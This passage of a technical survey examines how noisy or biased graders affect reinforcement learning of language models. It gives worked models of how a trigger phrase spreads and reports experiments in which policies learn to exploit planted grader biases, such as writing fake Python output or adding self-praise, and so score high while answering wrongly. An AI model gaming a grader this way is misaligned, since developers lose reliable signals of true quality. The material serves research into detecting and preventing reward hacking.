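Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B finish clean training within a point of each other, but at a J of 0.3 the Llama model loses 0.2 points and the Qwen model loses 27. Lv and colleagues found the opposite, with Llama less tolerant, so model family alone does not predict tolerance either. The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1.

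Gupta and Joshi point to three features of this set-up that make noise more harmful. The first is that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a policy that learned more slowly had no extra time to catch up.

They also used a KL penalty, which Plesner, Rad and Lv and their colleagues all left out. Under Dr. GRPO, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers should fall linearly with J once the policy settles. The results for Qwen3-0.6B lie almost exactly on such a line from a J of 1 down to 0.3, but at a J of 0.1 the measured accuracy was 48%, compared with the 58% predicted by the line. The Qwen3-4B results also fit a line, but those of the other three models do not. A short training budget produces nearly the same line early in training, so the fit doesn't show whether the KL penalty or the short budget is the cause.

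The set-up also lacked clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the accuracy of the uncorrected noisy run by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude from the same test that clipping steadies the updates but does not remove the effect of the errors. Budget, penalty and clipping therefore explain part of the gap between these results and the milder ones, and the response-level flips probably explain another part. None of these factors explains why two models in the same set-up differ by 27 points.

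Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report another large loss in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on mathematics with uncorrected grader errors, so the damage extended beyond the training task. But random error may not be the whole cause, because some of the errors depended on the format of the answer.

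The size of the losses Cai and colleagues measured is also hard to compare with the other results. Plesner and colleagues checked Cai and colleagues' scores against the models' technical reports and found that, in five of twelve cases, the report gave a higher score than Cai and colleagues measured even after clean training. The prompts, length limits and methods of extracting answers may all have differed, so this does not show that either set of scores is wrong.

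### Which kind of error costs more?

At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy ended 1.4 points lower with false positives alone than with false negatives alone. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* instead reports that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives when Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K.

Rad and colleagues' equation is consistent with both results. At equal J, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do while over half of the responses are wrong, and the reverse is true once fewer than half are.

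Rad and colleagues' policy got 13% of problems right at the start and 21% after clean training, so it never came near the halfway point. GSM8K is much easier. Even El Mansouri and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model got about 74% right after clean training, so the policies trained on GSM8K probably spent much of their training past the halfway point. This would reconcile the two results, but neither study tested it. If this explanation is right, which kind of error does more harm depends on how good the policy already is.

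An earlier version of Plesner and colleagues' paper advised developers to favour precision (the share of accepted responses that are right) over recall (the share of right responses that the grader accepts). The latest version withdraws this as general advice because the experiments could not separate the effects of accepting wrong responses from those of rejecting right ones.

### Does more computation close the gap?

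Rad and colleagues argue that extra computation can compensate for a noisy grader, as long as J is positive. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by increasing the number of responses per prompt. The gap between noisy and clean training persisted, and each increase in computation helped less than the one before.

But a larger group makes each update less random without strengthening the expected signal, whereas the theory predicts that a noisy run will catch up after more steps. The experiment therefore shows that larger groups cannot recover the signal lost to a weak grader, but it leaves open whether longer training can.

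The little evidence on longer training suggests that it does not close the gap with clean training. Some of Plesner and colleagues' runs continued past step 259, as far as step 479. Including the evaluations after step 259 did not raise the best score with 40% flips, which stayed at 0.817, about 8 points below clean training. Lv and colleagues' runs levelled off within 150 steps, with the 40% run below the clean one. Neither group used a KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why the scores levelled off. The equation describes learning on the training prompts, though, and scores on new problems can level off for other reasons. For example, Plesner and colleagues had only 374 training problems, which a policy can overfit.

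### Why do random rewards sometimes improve a policy?

A completely random reward has a J of 0, so a policy should learn nothing from it. Shao and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

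Researchers have offered several explanations:

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which can push the policy in a consistent direction even when the rewards are random. In their account, this push strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it on mathematics problems.
- Wu and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that was not contaminated, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
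- Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a signal, and they observed gains in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model.
- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes robustness to how well a task fits what the model can already do. Random rewards improved both of its models on two kinds of task outside standard mathematics, so the paper argues that contamination alone is not the explanation.

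These studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Under every explanation, the gain came from something the model had before training, not from the reward, which contained no information about the answers.

Other uninformative rewards have helped much less. At a J of 0, Rad and colleagues' policy gained 0.6 points, and Lv and colleagues' training failed. With 50% flips, Plesner and colleagues' policy improved from 0.487 to a best score of 0.599, probably because their penalty for omitting a code block was never flipped. The policy averaged only 0.355 late in training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model as Shao and colleagues but trained it on random answer keys, a different kind of error. This left the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than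 before training.

The gains from random rewards affect how to interpret the tolerance experiments on mathematics, because if a policy improves a great deal without any information from the grader, a noisy grader will look nearly as good as a perfect one. Lv and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. In a separate run, they rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit.

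Clean rewards reached a peak of 75.85%, only 5.6 points above the run that ignored the answers. Training with 40% flips peaked at 72.02%, 3.8 points below clean rewards. The noisy grader preserved about 95% of the clean run's gain over the untrained model, but about a third of its gain over the run that ignored the answers. The second fraction is rough because these are peak scores, but it is the better guide to what the grader's verdicts contributed. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report results for random rewards and for rewards that check only the format, and that they test on benchmarks newer than the model.

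Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. This matters because Qwen and Llama models also respond differently to wrong answer keys. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all of their training answers were corrupted, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems.

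Gains from random rewards also don't show that systematic errors are harmless, because a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but can't do anything to increase a random reward.

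## Why does training amplify a consistent error?

One description of training covers both random and systematic grader errors. We can sort the possible responses to a prompt into kinds, such as right answers, wrong answers, and wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. Each kind has an *acceptance probability*, the chance that the grader accepts a response of that kind. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds with the highest acceptance probabilities, whether or not the responses are right.

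### How acceptance probabilities steer the policy

Let $p_k$ be the policy's probability of producing kind $k$, $a_k$ the acceptance probability of that kind, and $m$ the average acceptance probability over all responses. In a large group, a response of kind $k$ has an average advantage of $A_k = (a_k - m)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A simple model of a training step multiplies each probability by an exponential of the advantage, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

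$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_k\, e^{\eta A_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta A_j}}$$

Rad and colleagues derive this rule for updates that carry a KL penalty on moving away from the current policy. Dividing the rule for one kind by the rule for another removes both the sum and the average $m$:

$$\left(\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right)^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_j}{p_k}\; e^{\eta\,(a_j - a_k)/\sigma}$$

The odds between two kinds of response therefore depend only on the difference between their acceptance probabilities, and this difference compounds at every step. Here are the acceptance probabilities for two graders, one that makes random errors and one that accepts anything containing the word "crystal" but is otherwise perfect.

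| Kind of response | Random errors (FPR 20%, FNR 10%) | Accepts anything with "crystal" |
|---|---|---|
| Right, without the word | 0.9 | 1 |
| Right, with the word | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wrong, without the word | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the word | 0.2 | 1 |

Under random error, acceptance depends only on correctness. The grader's acceptance rate is therefore higher for right answers than for wrong ones by J (here 0.7), and training favors right answers whenever J is positive. Under the systematic error, the grader accepts wrong responses that contain the word as often as right ones.

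A tie alone would do little harm. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealised form of GRPO with a KL penalty, in which the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately. The acceptance probability settles above its starting value, and training multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so if 2% of accepted responses are wrong at the start, 2% are still wrong at the end. Gupta and Joshi note that the result holds for any yes-or-no reward, so GRPO amplifies false positives along with right answers.

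With real policies, the tie breaks in the trigger's favor because a trigger is easier to produce reliably than a right answer. A policy that works through a hard problem succeeds on only some attempts. Training can make such attempts more common, but their acceptance probability is still just their success rate. A phrase that always satisfies the grader has an acceptance probability of 1, so it has the advantage on every problem that the policy does not reliably solve.

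### A trigger in 1% of responses

Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain a trigger and that the grader always accepts them. The grader judges all other responses perfectly, and half of them are right. Each update multiplies the odds of the trigger by exp(0.1 × the reward gap). The gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.05}$, or about 5%, per step. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 1 to 1 after

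$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.05} \approx 92 \text{ steps}$$

What happens to true quality depends on whether the trigger spoils the answer:

| Step | Responses with the trigger | Responses accepted | Right answers, if the trigger is harmless | Right answers, if triggered responses are always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 50 | 11% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 92 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
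| 125 | 84% | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| 184 | 99% | 99.5% | 50% | 0.5% |

An accuracy check before training would have found almost no errors. If the trigger is harmless, the grader accepts 1% of wrong responses and rejects no right ones, so J is 0.99. If triggered responses are always wrong, J is 0.98. A rarer trigger doesn't help much, because the time it takes to spread grows only logarithmically as its starting odds shrink. A trigger that starts in 0.01% of responses reaches half of all responses after 184 steps, only twice as long as one that starts in 1%.

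The main simplification is that the success rate of the other responses stays at 50%. In real training it should rise, which narrows the gap. Suppose that ordinary attempts improve too, and that each step multiplies their odds of being right by $e^{r}$. Over the whole run, the logarithm of the trigger's odds then rises by only $0.1 \times \ln 2 / r$. The result depends on how fast the policy learns the task:

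- If $r$ is 0.1, the policy learns the task as fast as the rule allows, and the trigger ends up in 2% of responses.
- If $r$ is 0.02, the trigger ends up in 24%.
- If $r$ is 0.01, it ends up in 91%.

The trigger therefore takes over when the task is hard to learn. This fits Gupta and Joshi's report that, in coding tasks where the policy could overwrite the evaluator, hacking returned after early failures most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

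GRPO's normalisation gives triggers the largest advantage on prompts that the policy cannot yet solve. Mroueh shows that when the grader accepts a share $m$ of a group of responses, each accepted response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$. If a trigger produces the only accepted response out of 16, that response gets +3.9. On an easy prompt where the grader accepts 15 of 16, each accepted response gets +0.26.

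The figure of 92 steps is not a forecast. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, shortens the time to about 45 steps. In Rad and colleagues' simplest model of plain GRPO, which has no KL penalty, the frequency of rare kinds of response changes much more slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, that model needs about 2,200 steps. Chance also affects the time, because a trigger with a frequency of 1% appears in only 15% of groups of 16. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the biases that policies learned to exploit in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took between 68 and 478 steps to show.

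### How a trigger spreads from prompt to prompt

A trigger, such as a phrase that the grader wrongly rewards, can be the same for every prompt, even though the right answer differs. The policy uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so each group of responses in which the trigger raises the reward pushes those parameters in a similar direction. Learning to solve one arithmetic problem helps the policy with the next only to the extent that it has learned a general method, whereas it can reuse a phrase unchanged.

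Egashira and colleagues generated enough arithmetic problems that their policies never saw the same one twice. When their grader accepted answers that were merely close, its false positive rate still rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so the policy must have learned from earlier problems to give close but wrong answers to new ones.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for when accepted errors gain on right answers. They call an accepted wrong response a *hack*, and write $q$ for the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that make right responses, hacks and rejected responses more probable. The hacked share grows if and only if

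$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term *leakage*. It is positive when a change that favours right responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over right responses. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative and rises with $q$, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are.

Suppose a policy has only three possible responses, one right, one hack and one rejected, and each has its own parameter. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. A trigger that starts at 1% would shrink relative to the right answer. For a rare trigger to grow, the leakage has to be close to zero or positive, which can happen when many prompts and responses share the same parameters.

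Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The model could therefore pass every prompt by copying the hint, whereas to answer correctly it had to work out the replacement each time. It first learned from examples that contained equal numbers of correct responses and responses that exploited the grader. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

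The initial share of hacks among accepted responses also matters. In a simulation with a much simpler policy, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator of training that stores, for each prompt, the probabilities of three behaviours (correct, hacking and other). Behaviour can spread between prompts, because the outcomes on one prompt can change the probabilities on the rest. The simulator does not model the policy's parameters. It predicted fairly accurately when hacking takes over, which suggests that tracking kinds of behaviour captures much of what happens in training, although this does not show how much the spread between prompts contributes.

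### When the grader accepts almost everything

Once a trigger is common, further training has little effect on the policy. If the grader accepts 95% of responses, 44% of groups of 16 contain no rejection, so all their rewards are equal and they don't change the policy. When the grader accepts 99.5%, as it does after 184 steps in the worked example, 92% of groups have no effect.

The few remaining updates reinforce the trigger further, because the rejected responses in those groups are wrong answers without it, and a single rejection among 16 responses gets an advantage of −3.9. Nothing pushes the policy to drop the trigger, since a right answer without it earns no more than a wrong answer with it. Among responses that contain the trigger, the grader accepts right and wrong answers alike, so its J is 0 and the policy has no incentive to improve at the task. True quality then stalls or falls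 depending on whether the habit that comes with the trigger helps or hurts the answer. Egashira and colleagues measure this effect as *conditional advantage*.

With a rubric, this loss of signal can affect one criterion at a time. If every response about floating ice mentions crystals and the grader always counts this as an explanation of the lattice, the lattice criterion adds 0.3 to every reward. This constant drops out of the advantages, so the criterion no longer influences training. The policy can still learn from the density criterion.

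### Why training removes false negatives and keeps false positives

A systematic false negative makes the grader less likely to accept right responses that have the trigger, so training moves the policy away from the trigger. In the reverse of the worked example, half of all responses use a format that the grader always rejects, and half of the others are right. The gap is again 0.5, but it now works against the trigger, whose share falls from 50% to 1% in the same 92 steps. The grader's errors disappear along with the format, and J rises towards 1. With a systematic false positive, each step instead makes the response that causes the error more common.

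Even when a policy can avoid a false negative, it learns more slowly while most right answers earn no reward, and it may give up a format that users would prefer. It can avoid the error only if the grader accepts some other right answer. Egashira and colleagues' Qwen policy got around a grader that rejected all English answers by switching to Chinese, but if a grader rejects every answer on some subject, no change in wording helps and the policy learns nothing from those prompts.

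### Corrupted rewards

Researchers were concerned about consistent reward errors before language models were trained with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that moves between states. Each state has a true reward, which a *corruption function* turns into an observed reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, collecting a high observed reward but losing every race. For a language model, each response corresponds to a state, the gold reward to the true reward, and the proxy reward to the observed reward.

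Their first theorem shows that an agent cannot solve the problem without some assumption about the corruption. Without one, every possible world has a mirror world in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1 - r$ instead, and the corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent sees the same data in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means any true reward it gains in one world it loses in the other. Every strategy's worst-case *regret* is therefore at least half the largest regret possible, where regret is the true reward the agent misses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards.

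Moya and colleagues make a similar argument about training records. A grader's scores are the same whether the responses it accepted are all correct or include some hacks, so no monitor based only on those scores can distinguish the two cases.

The second theorem is closer to the worked example. Everitt and colleagues allow only a few corrupt states, and they make the environment easy, with many high-reward states and no traps. Even so, they construct a case with 100 states, at most two of them corrupt, where an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret of 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. An agent that uses the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does no better, because it also settles on a state that looks good and has no way to check whether it is.

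The loss occurs because the agent seeks the highest observed reward, which leads it to a corrupt state if that state has the highest score. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that instead picks at random among all the states with a high observed reward has a regret of at most 0.26 under the same conditions. They also prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a place known to be reliable, or from more than twice as many places as there are corrupt states.

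### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy can make the true reward worse. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the policies' average rewards under the two functions (not Youden's J). Take a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards it for only two of them, the pair is unhackable. The proxy may fail to notice an improvement, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so the pair is hackable.

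Skalse and colleagues prove that across all policies that can choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. Unless two such sums rise in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds among only the policies with nearly optimal reward. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to the theorem for this case.

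Hackability gives another way to separate the two types of error. Random errors with the same rates on every prompt only shift and rescale the average gold reward, so if J is positive, proxy and gold reward rank all policies alike and the pair is unhackable. If J differs between prompts, the ranking can be wrong, because gains on high-J prompts raise the proxy reward more. With a systematic false positive, a policy that always produces the trigger and is always wrong scores 1, above an honest policy that is right 90% of the time, so the pair is hackable even if the grader's J on the untrained policy's responses is 0.99.

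Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, but training may never come near that pair. The theorem also assumes that a policy can set its probabilities freely, while a neural network can reach only some combinations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as the starting one. By that definition, the trigger in the worked example causes hacking only if it makes the answers worse.

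### What the theory does not yet cover

Neither body of theory predicts what GRPO will do with a particular grader. Everitt and colleagues prove what happens in the worst case, and Skalse and colleagues prove which policies exist, but neither group describes how a policy changes during training. Rad and colleagues do, but only for errors that depend solely on correctness. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a similar analysis for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

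Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap. Their analysis assumes that the grader never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the randomness of small groups, both of which matter for a rare trigger. Their growth condition applies only to the current policy. The directions $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ change as the parameters move, so a hacked share that is growing now may later shrink.

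For now, the best predictions come from fitting earlier runs. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. Their data show that the onset depends on more than the starting frequency and the reward gap, the only two factors in the worked example. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset. The onset also shifted with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied by chance between repeated runs of the same set-up.

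The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model in eight new set-ups. Its predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. The simulator needs reference runs with the same prompts and the same loophole, so it cannot predict how training will go with a grader that nobody has trained against.

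## What happens when a known bias is planted in the grader?

To plant a bias, researchers start with a grader they trust and add a rule that makes it wrong in one known way. They then record how often the policy triggers the rule and what happens to true quality. This gives them a known error to track. With an ordinary grader, they rarely have a full list of errors, so they can't say in advance which ones a policy will exploit.

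Two sets of experiments from 2026 planted known biases in very different kinds of grader. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a program that marks arithmetic. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment that adds a hidden bonus to a rubric grader's score.

### Arithmetic with an exact answer key

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that both models got roughly 20% right at the start and about 90% right after training with an accurate grader, which left plenty of room for the harm from a bad grader to show. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each problem. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

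The results fell into four outcomes. In the *ideal* case, the grader makes practically no errors during training. In a *delay*, true accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off well below the ideal run. In a *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero.

After training, they tested each policy on 500 fresh problems. The table shows how often a single attempt was right.

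| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
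| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In some of the OLMo runs, the errors may have done more than delay learning. With 50% random false negatives, the policy finished 13.5 points below clean training, and the run ended too early to show whether it would catch up. Differences of a few points between single runs mean little, but the overall outcomes look solid. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds and with two other training algorithms, and the general pattern held each time. It also held for OLMo3-32B, which they trained for 250 steps.

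Systematic false negatives did about as much harm as random errors, even when the grader rejected every answer in English. With that grader, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language-detection software.

The systematic false positives were far more damaging, but training with "Certainly" led to a plateau, while training with "python" led to a collapse. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training. It could still do the sums but had not learned to do them reliably, as one would expect when the grader accepts nearly everything. The policy trained with "python" solved only 4.0% in 16 attempts.

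### Why one keyword stalls training and another ruins it

One word is enough to fool either keyword grader, but the rest of the policy's answer depended on the word. With the "Certainly" grader, the policy opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. With the "python" grader, it wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by an output it had made up, since it cannot run code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

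Training therefore reinforces a whole pattern of behavior that contains the trigger. To measure whether that pattern helps or hurts, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that response $y_i$ would have under a perfect grader. Suppose two of four responses are right and have advantages of +1 each, while the two wrong ones have −1 each. The trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the two right responses, and 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong response.

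To test the measure, they looked for three-word phrases that OLMo already used before training. They sampled 10,240 responses and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them, which left 149 after they removed phrases with symbols. Thirty had a positive conditional advantage. They trained one policy for each of these, and one for each of a random quarter of the 119 negative phrases, with a grader that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

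| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | Uses the phrase at each addition and often gets the sum right |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in ordinary working |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | Solves the problem and drops the phrase |
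| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | Repeats the instructions and gives no answer |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads even if it is fairly rare, because it tends to appear alongside right answers and training reinforces both. Once nearly every response contains the phrase, learning plateaus.

Whether a phrase with a negative conditional advantage spreads during training depends on how common it is at the start. Reinforcing the phrase tends to come at the expense of reinforcing right answers, and vice versa. "Let me verify" was too rare to spread, but "Reason step by", which the policy could copy from the prompt, was common enough.

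This fits Moya and colleagues' growth condition, which adds leakage and hack bias. Conditional advantage is similar to leakage, since both measure whether moving toward right answers also moves the policy toward the trigger. Hack bias grows with the share of accepted responses that are wrong. OLMo got about 16% of problems right before training, so wrong answers with "let me verify" made up roughly a quarter of what the grader accepted at the start, and wrong answers with "reason step by" made up about two fifths. Neither group tested the connection, but it would explain how a twofold difference in frequency could make one phrase harmless and the other disastrous.

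Conditional advantage predicts the direction of the damage better than its size. A value of −0.13 means responses with the phrase were only slightly worse than the rest of their group, yet the policy ended up with almost no right answers. The untrained model used "reason step by" in responses that were sometimes right, whereas the trained one repeated the instructions and never got to the sum. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare triggers, since even the rarest phrases started at 5%. Egashira and colleagues trained only one policy per phrase.

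The measure also depends on the policy, not only on the phrase. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" grader did no harm because the model never wrote the word. The "Certainly" grader led to a much lower plateau than it did with the base models. They suggest that the instruction-tuned model often gets sums right without the word, so the word has little connection with correctness and rewarding it helps less.

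### One-sided near misses

The grader that accepts answers within 10% of the right one is symmetric, because it accepts misses on both sides. Egashira and colleagues also tested graders that accept only the upper or only the lower half of this range. A one-sided grader makes strictly fewer errors, because it accepts only some of the wrong answers that the symmetric grader accepts. A developer who compared the two before training would choose the one-sided grader. Both policies still ended up worse than with the symmetric grader, and OLMo much worse.

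Egashira and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that the one-sided range pushes the policy toward overestimating or underestimating. For example, suppose a policy can't yet do exact arithmetic, and its answers miss their target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3%.

| Where the policy aims | Accepted if the range is ±10% | Accepted if the range is 0 to +10% |
|---|---|---|
| At the right answer | 99.9% | 50% |
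| 5% too high | 95% | 90% |

The symmetric grader accepts a range centered on the right answer, so a policy with imprecise arithmetic does best by aiming at that answer, and it stops learning once it is roughly right. The one-sided grader accepts a range with the right answer at its edge, so the policy can nearly double its reward by aiming too high, and it keeps learning to do so.

Even a symmetric range can harm training. With the instruction-tuned model, near-miss graders led to collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. One of the OLMo and Qwen set-ups, which used the algorithm Dr. GRPO, stayed on its plateau until about step 200 and then began to decline slowly.

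### Triggers that work only some of the time

To imitate a grader that doesn't always repeat its mistake, Egashira and colleagues made the planted triggers work only 80% or 50% of the time.

When "python" triggered acceptance 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy dropped at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not adopt the trick and learned almost as fast as with a clean grader, because a trigger that works half of the time gives no advantage once the policy solves more than half of the problems.

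"Certainly" is a different case because the policy can use the word and still solve the problem. If every response contains it, the grader accepts all the right answers and a fraction $p$ of the wrong ones, so its J is $1-p$. J is 0 if the trigger always works, 0.2 if it works 80% of the time and 0.5 if it works 50% of the time, and the results improved as J rose. A trigger that works only some of the time turns the systematic error into something like random error.

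Some triggers are hard for a policy to hit, even when the grader accepts every response that does. When the grader accepted any response whose length fell within a set interval, its false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the bias only delayed the policy's learning. Intervals were easier to exploit if they were wider or near a length of 300, which is about where responses settle under a clean grader.

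Two errors in the same grader can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined "Certainly" with the rejection of English answers, Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. The same combination made OLMo collapse. Such interactions make it hard to predict the effect of a grader with many flaws from tests of one flaw at a time. In the "python" runs, using a perfect grader on some of the steps prevented collapse only when it scored every second step.

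### A hidden bonus in a rubric grader

Arithmetic has a single right answer, and the planted errors gave full credit or none. In CHERRL, the policy writes open-ended text and the bias adds to a score that otherwise reflects quality. One grader scores each response against its rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second looks only for the planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy receives

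$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{gold}} + 0.5\,b$$

Both graders are the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained with GRPO. They used two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. For each, they planted four biases, one per run:

- *Wording* rewards particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a "feel free" closing on HealthBench.
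- *Tone* rewards blessings and warm, reassuring closings.
- *Self-praise* rewards a response that praises itself, for example by adding that it meets all the user's needs.
- *Format* rewards a fixed structure in three parts.

To date the start of hacking precisely, the researchers defined its *onset* as the training step at which two measures both reach a threshold. The first is the average gap between proxy and gold reward. The second is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the planted feature, according to simple text-matching rules. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds, with a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 and a share of 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that about 16% to 24% of all responses were earning it.

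The *odds ratio* in the table is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. It covers responses from the first 60 steps, and a response counts as good if its gold reward is above 0.5. For example, if 5% of good responses and 10% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.47. The ratio is above 1 when the feature is more common in good responses and below 1 when it is more common in poor ones.

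| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
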